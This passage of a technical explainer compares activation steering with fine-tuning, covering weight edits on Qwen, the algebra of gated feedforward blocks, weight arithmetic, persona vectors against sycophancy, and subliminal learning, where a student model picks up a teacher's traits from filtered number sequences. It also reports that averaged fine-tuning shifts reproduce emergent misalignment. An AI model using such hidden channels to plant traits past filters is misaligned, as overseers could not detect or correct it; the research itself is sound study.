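The linear program roughly matches Astra's edit with an eighth as many changed weights. In the last row, the direction comes from Qwen's own answers, whose tokens a simple repetition detector sorted into looping and productive. This direction does slightly worse on mathematics, in line with Wang and colleagues' preference for synthetic pairs, but it didn't require a language model to write examples. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect, so the dependence on the input may matter less here than the direction.

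None of these edits gave Qwen new mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the untouched model scored 44% to 52% with its "thinking" mode off, its default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Like steering vectors generally, a direction written into the weights can't give a model an ability it doesn't already have.

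Nobody in this exchange tried the method on a style, but the algebra would be the same. An edit computed from pairs of formal and informal texts would counteract any informality a block was about to add. A condition like Barry's second one could keep the edit from affecting text that was already formal.

### Reading fine-tuning as a shift

Any change to the weights also changes the activations. Let δ(x) be the fine-tuned model's activation for a token minus the original model's, at the same layer and on the same text. Adila and colleagues call δ(x) an "oracle" because adding it to the original activation would reproduce the fine-tuned one exactly. It gives steering a target to match, but it isn't a practical method because computing it requires the fine-tuned model.

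Their analysis of small changes shows how close the match can be. Most current models use a gated feedforward block, which computes

F(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here h is the block's input, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shifting the input by a small Δh changes W_g h by W_g Δh, while fine-tuning W_g changes it by (ΔW_g)h. If these two changes are equal, and the same holds for W_u, the rest of the block receives the same numbers either way. Fine-tuning W_d adds one more term, (ΔW_d)m, where m stands for the values inside the block. Steering after the block can add a matching term, but steering before it cannot.

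Even then, the required shift usually depends on the input, because (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_d)m do. A steering vector can supply only the average shift and, as in Im and Li's theorem, cannot reproduce the variation around it.

If fine-tuning shifts the activations at two tokens by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average shift is (3, 0), which accounts for 9 of the 10 units of average squared length. If the shifts are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and accounts for only 1 of the 10. Reading fine-tuning as a vector makes sense in the first case but not in the second. However, an average shift that accounts for a small share of the change in activations could still have a large effect on the text.

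Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated requests too. They then added the average shift in activations caused by the fine-tuning to the original model, and this reproduced the broad side effects. Similarly, if someone fine-tunes a model on a company's house style and uses the average shift as a style vector, the vector may also include unwanted effects of the training.

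*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* subtracts weight changes instead of activations. It fine-tunes a model once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, which changes the weights by Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, and then adds λ(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) to the original weights. This often generalised further than activation steering before it damaged the model's general abilities, possibly because a difference between weights preserves how the change depends on the input, which averaging activations discards. The method requires two rounds of fine-tuning, and its direction has as many numbers as the weights it changes.

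### Learning Shakespeare from numbers

The strongest evidence that training can install a steering vector comes from subliminal learning. A "teacher" model is told to love cats but writes only sequences of numbers. A "student" that starts from the same original model trains on those numbers and comes to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that students based on Qwen2.5-7B chose cats as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model, even though the researchers had filtered out number sequences with any recognisable link to cats.

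They then replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector. To compute it, they used 100 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair had an added instruction such as "respond in pirate speak". They recorded the model's activations on both prompts and took the mean difference at the marker that opens the model's answer. The steered teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences, and they fine-tuned the student on these with a rank-8 LoRA.

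The vectors for happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean English, nature and conciseness steered ordinary prose well. The vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang were weak, and those styles appeared in less than 20% of the steered teacher's answers. The researchers also tried random vectors and randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder.

Every student learned its teacher's vector. Within 1,000 training steps, the average change in the student's activations had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector, even when the vector was random. But students acquired the trait itself only from the five strong vectors. For example, a student could pick up a Shakespearean manner from training on numbers alone, but a vector that barely produced slang in the teacher didn't produce it in the student.

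A short calculation helps to explain why even random vectors transfer. Let p_v be the steered teacher's probabilities and p₀ the original model's. Averaged over texts y that the teacher writes,

mean [log p_v(y) − log p₀(y)] ≥ 0

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is positive unless steering leaves the probabilities unchanged. So adding v to the original model makes the teacher's numbers more probable on average. The student is trained to make those numbers more probable, and learning v is one way to do that. When Blank and colleagues added the vector for the cat instruction to the original model, the loss per token on the teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the reduction from putting the instruction itself in the prompt.

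The calculation doesn't guarantee that training will learn v, because other weight changes could also make the numbers more probable. In the cat experiments, the preference transferred with LoRA and Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately. It didn't transfer with plain gradient descent, even at a similar training loss. Full fine-tuning on data from steered teachers transferred the vectors, but more weakly.

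A vector also doesn't account for everything the student learns. In a variant where the teacher had been fine-tuned to like cats, adding the student's average shift to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference. Removing the direction of that shift from the student eliminated over 80% of the preference. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the later layers are non-linear.

Blank and colleagues found a counterexample in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student network can reach over 50% accuracy by imitating outputs of its teacher that have nothing to do with the digits. When the researchers let only the biases change, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing. The student is evidently learning something other than a set of constant vectors.

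### Predicting and limiting what training changes

If fine-tuning installs a vector, a user may be able to predict the effects of fine-tuning by testing the vector first. Blank and colleagues tried this with 16 animals. The better an animal's vector steered the original model, the more strongly students tended to prefer that animal after training, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for Qwen. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students didn't acquire one either.

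Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to personality traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It computes a difference-of-means vector for each trait and measures how far fine-tuning moves the activations along it. Larger shifts correlate with larger changes in the trait, so the vectors can help identify training data that would change a model's personality in unwanted ways.

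The paper also limits such changes by adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The bias equivalence helps explain why this works. Suppose the training texts would be most probable if the activations moved 3 units along the sycophancy vector. If a temporary bias already supplies those 3 units, changing the weights to supply them would do little to lower the loss. Removing the bias then leaves a model that has learned the rest of the data but much less of the sycophancy. A user could try the same with style, for example to teach a model facts from cheerful advertisements without it adopting their tone.

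### What "no training" means

"No training" describes only how a vector was obtained, and using the vector may still involve changing the weights. Astra's edit changed the weights without any gradient training. Cao and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to obtain their vector, but using it doesn't change the weights. Once a vector is in the bias, you can't tell from its form whether it came from averaging or from gradients.

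Despite this equivalence, fine-tuning can do more than a computed vector. Any constant vector can be written into the weights as a bias, but most weight changes do more than add a constant vector, and the average shift they cause may leave out the part that matters. Saving a computed vector into the weights produces a new model. Like a fine-tuned model, it needs testing because it can have side effects on unrelated requests.
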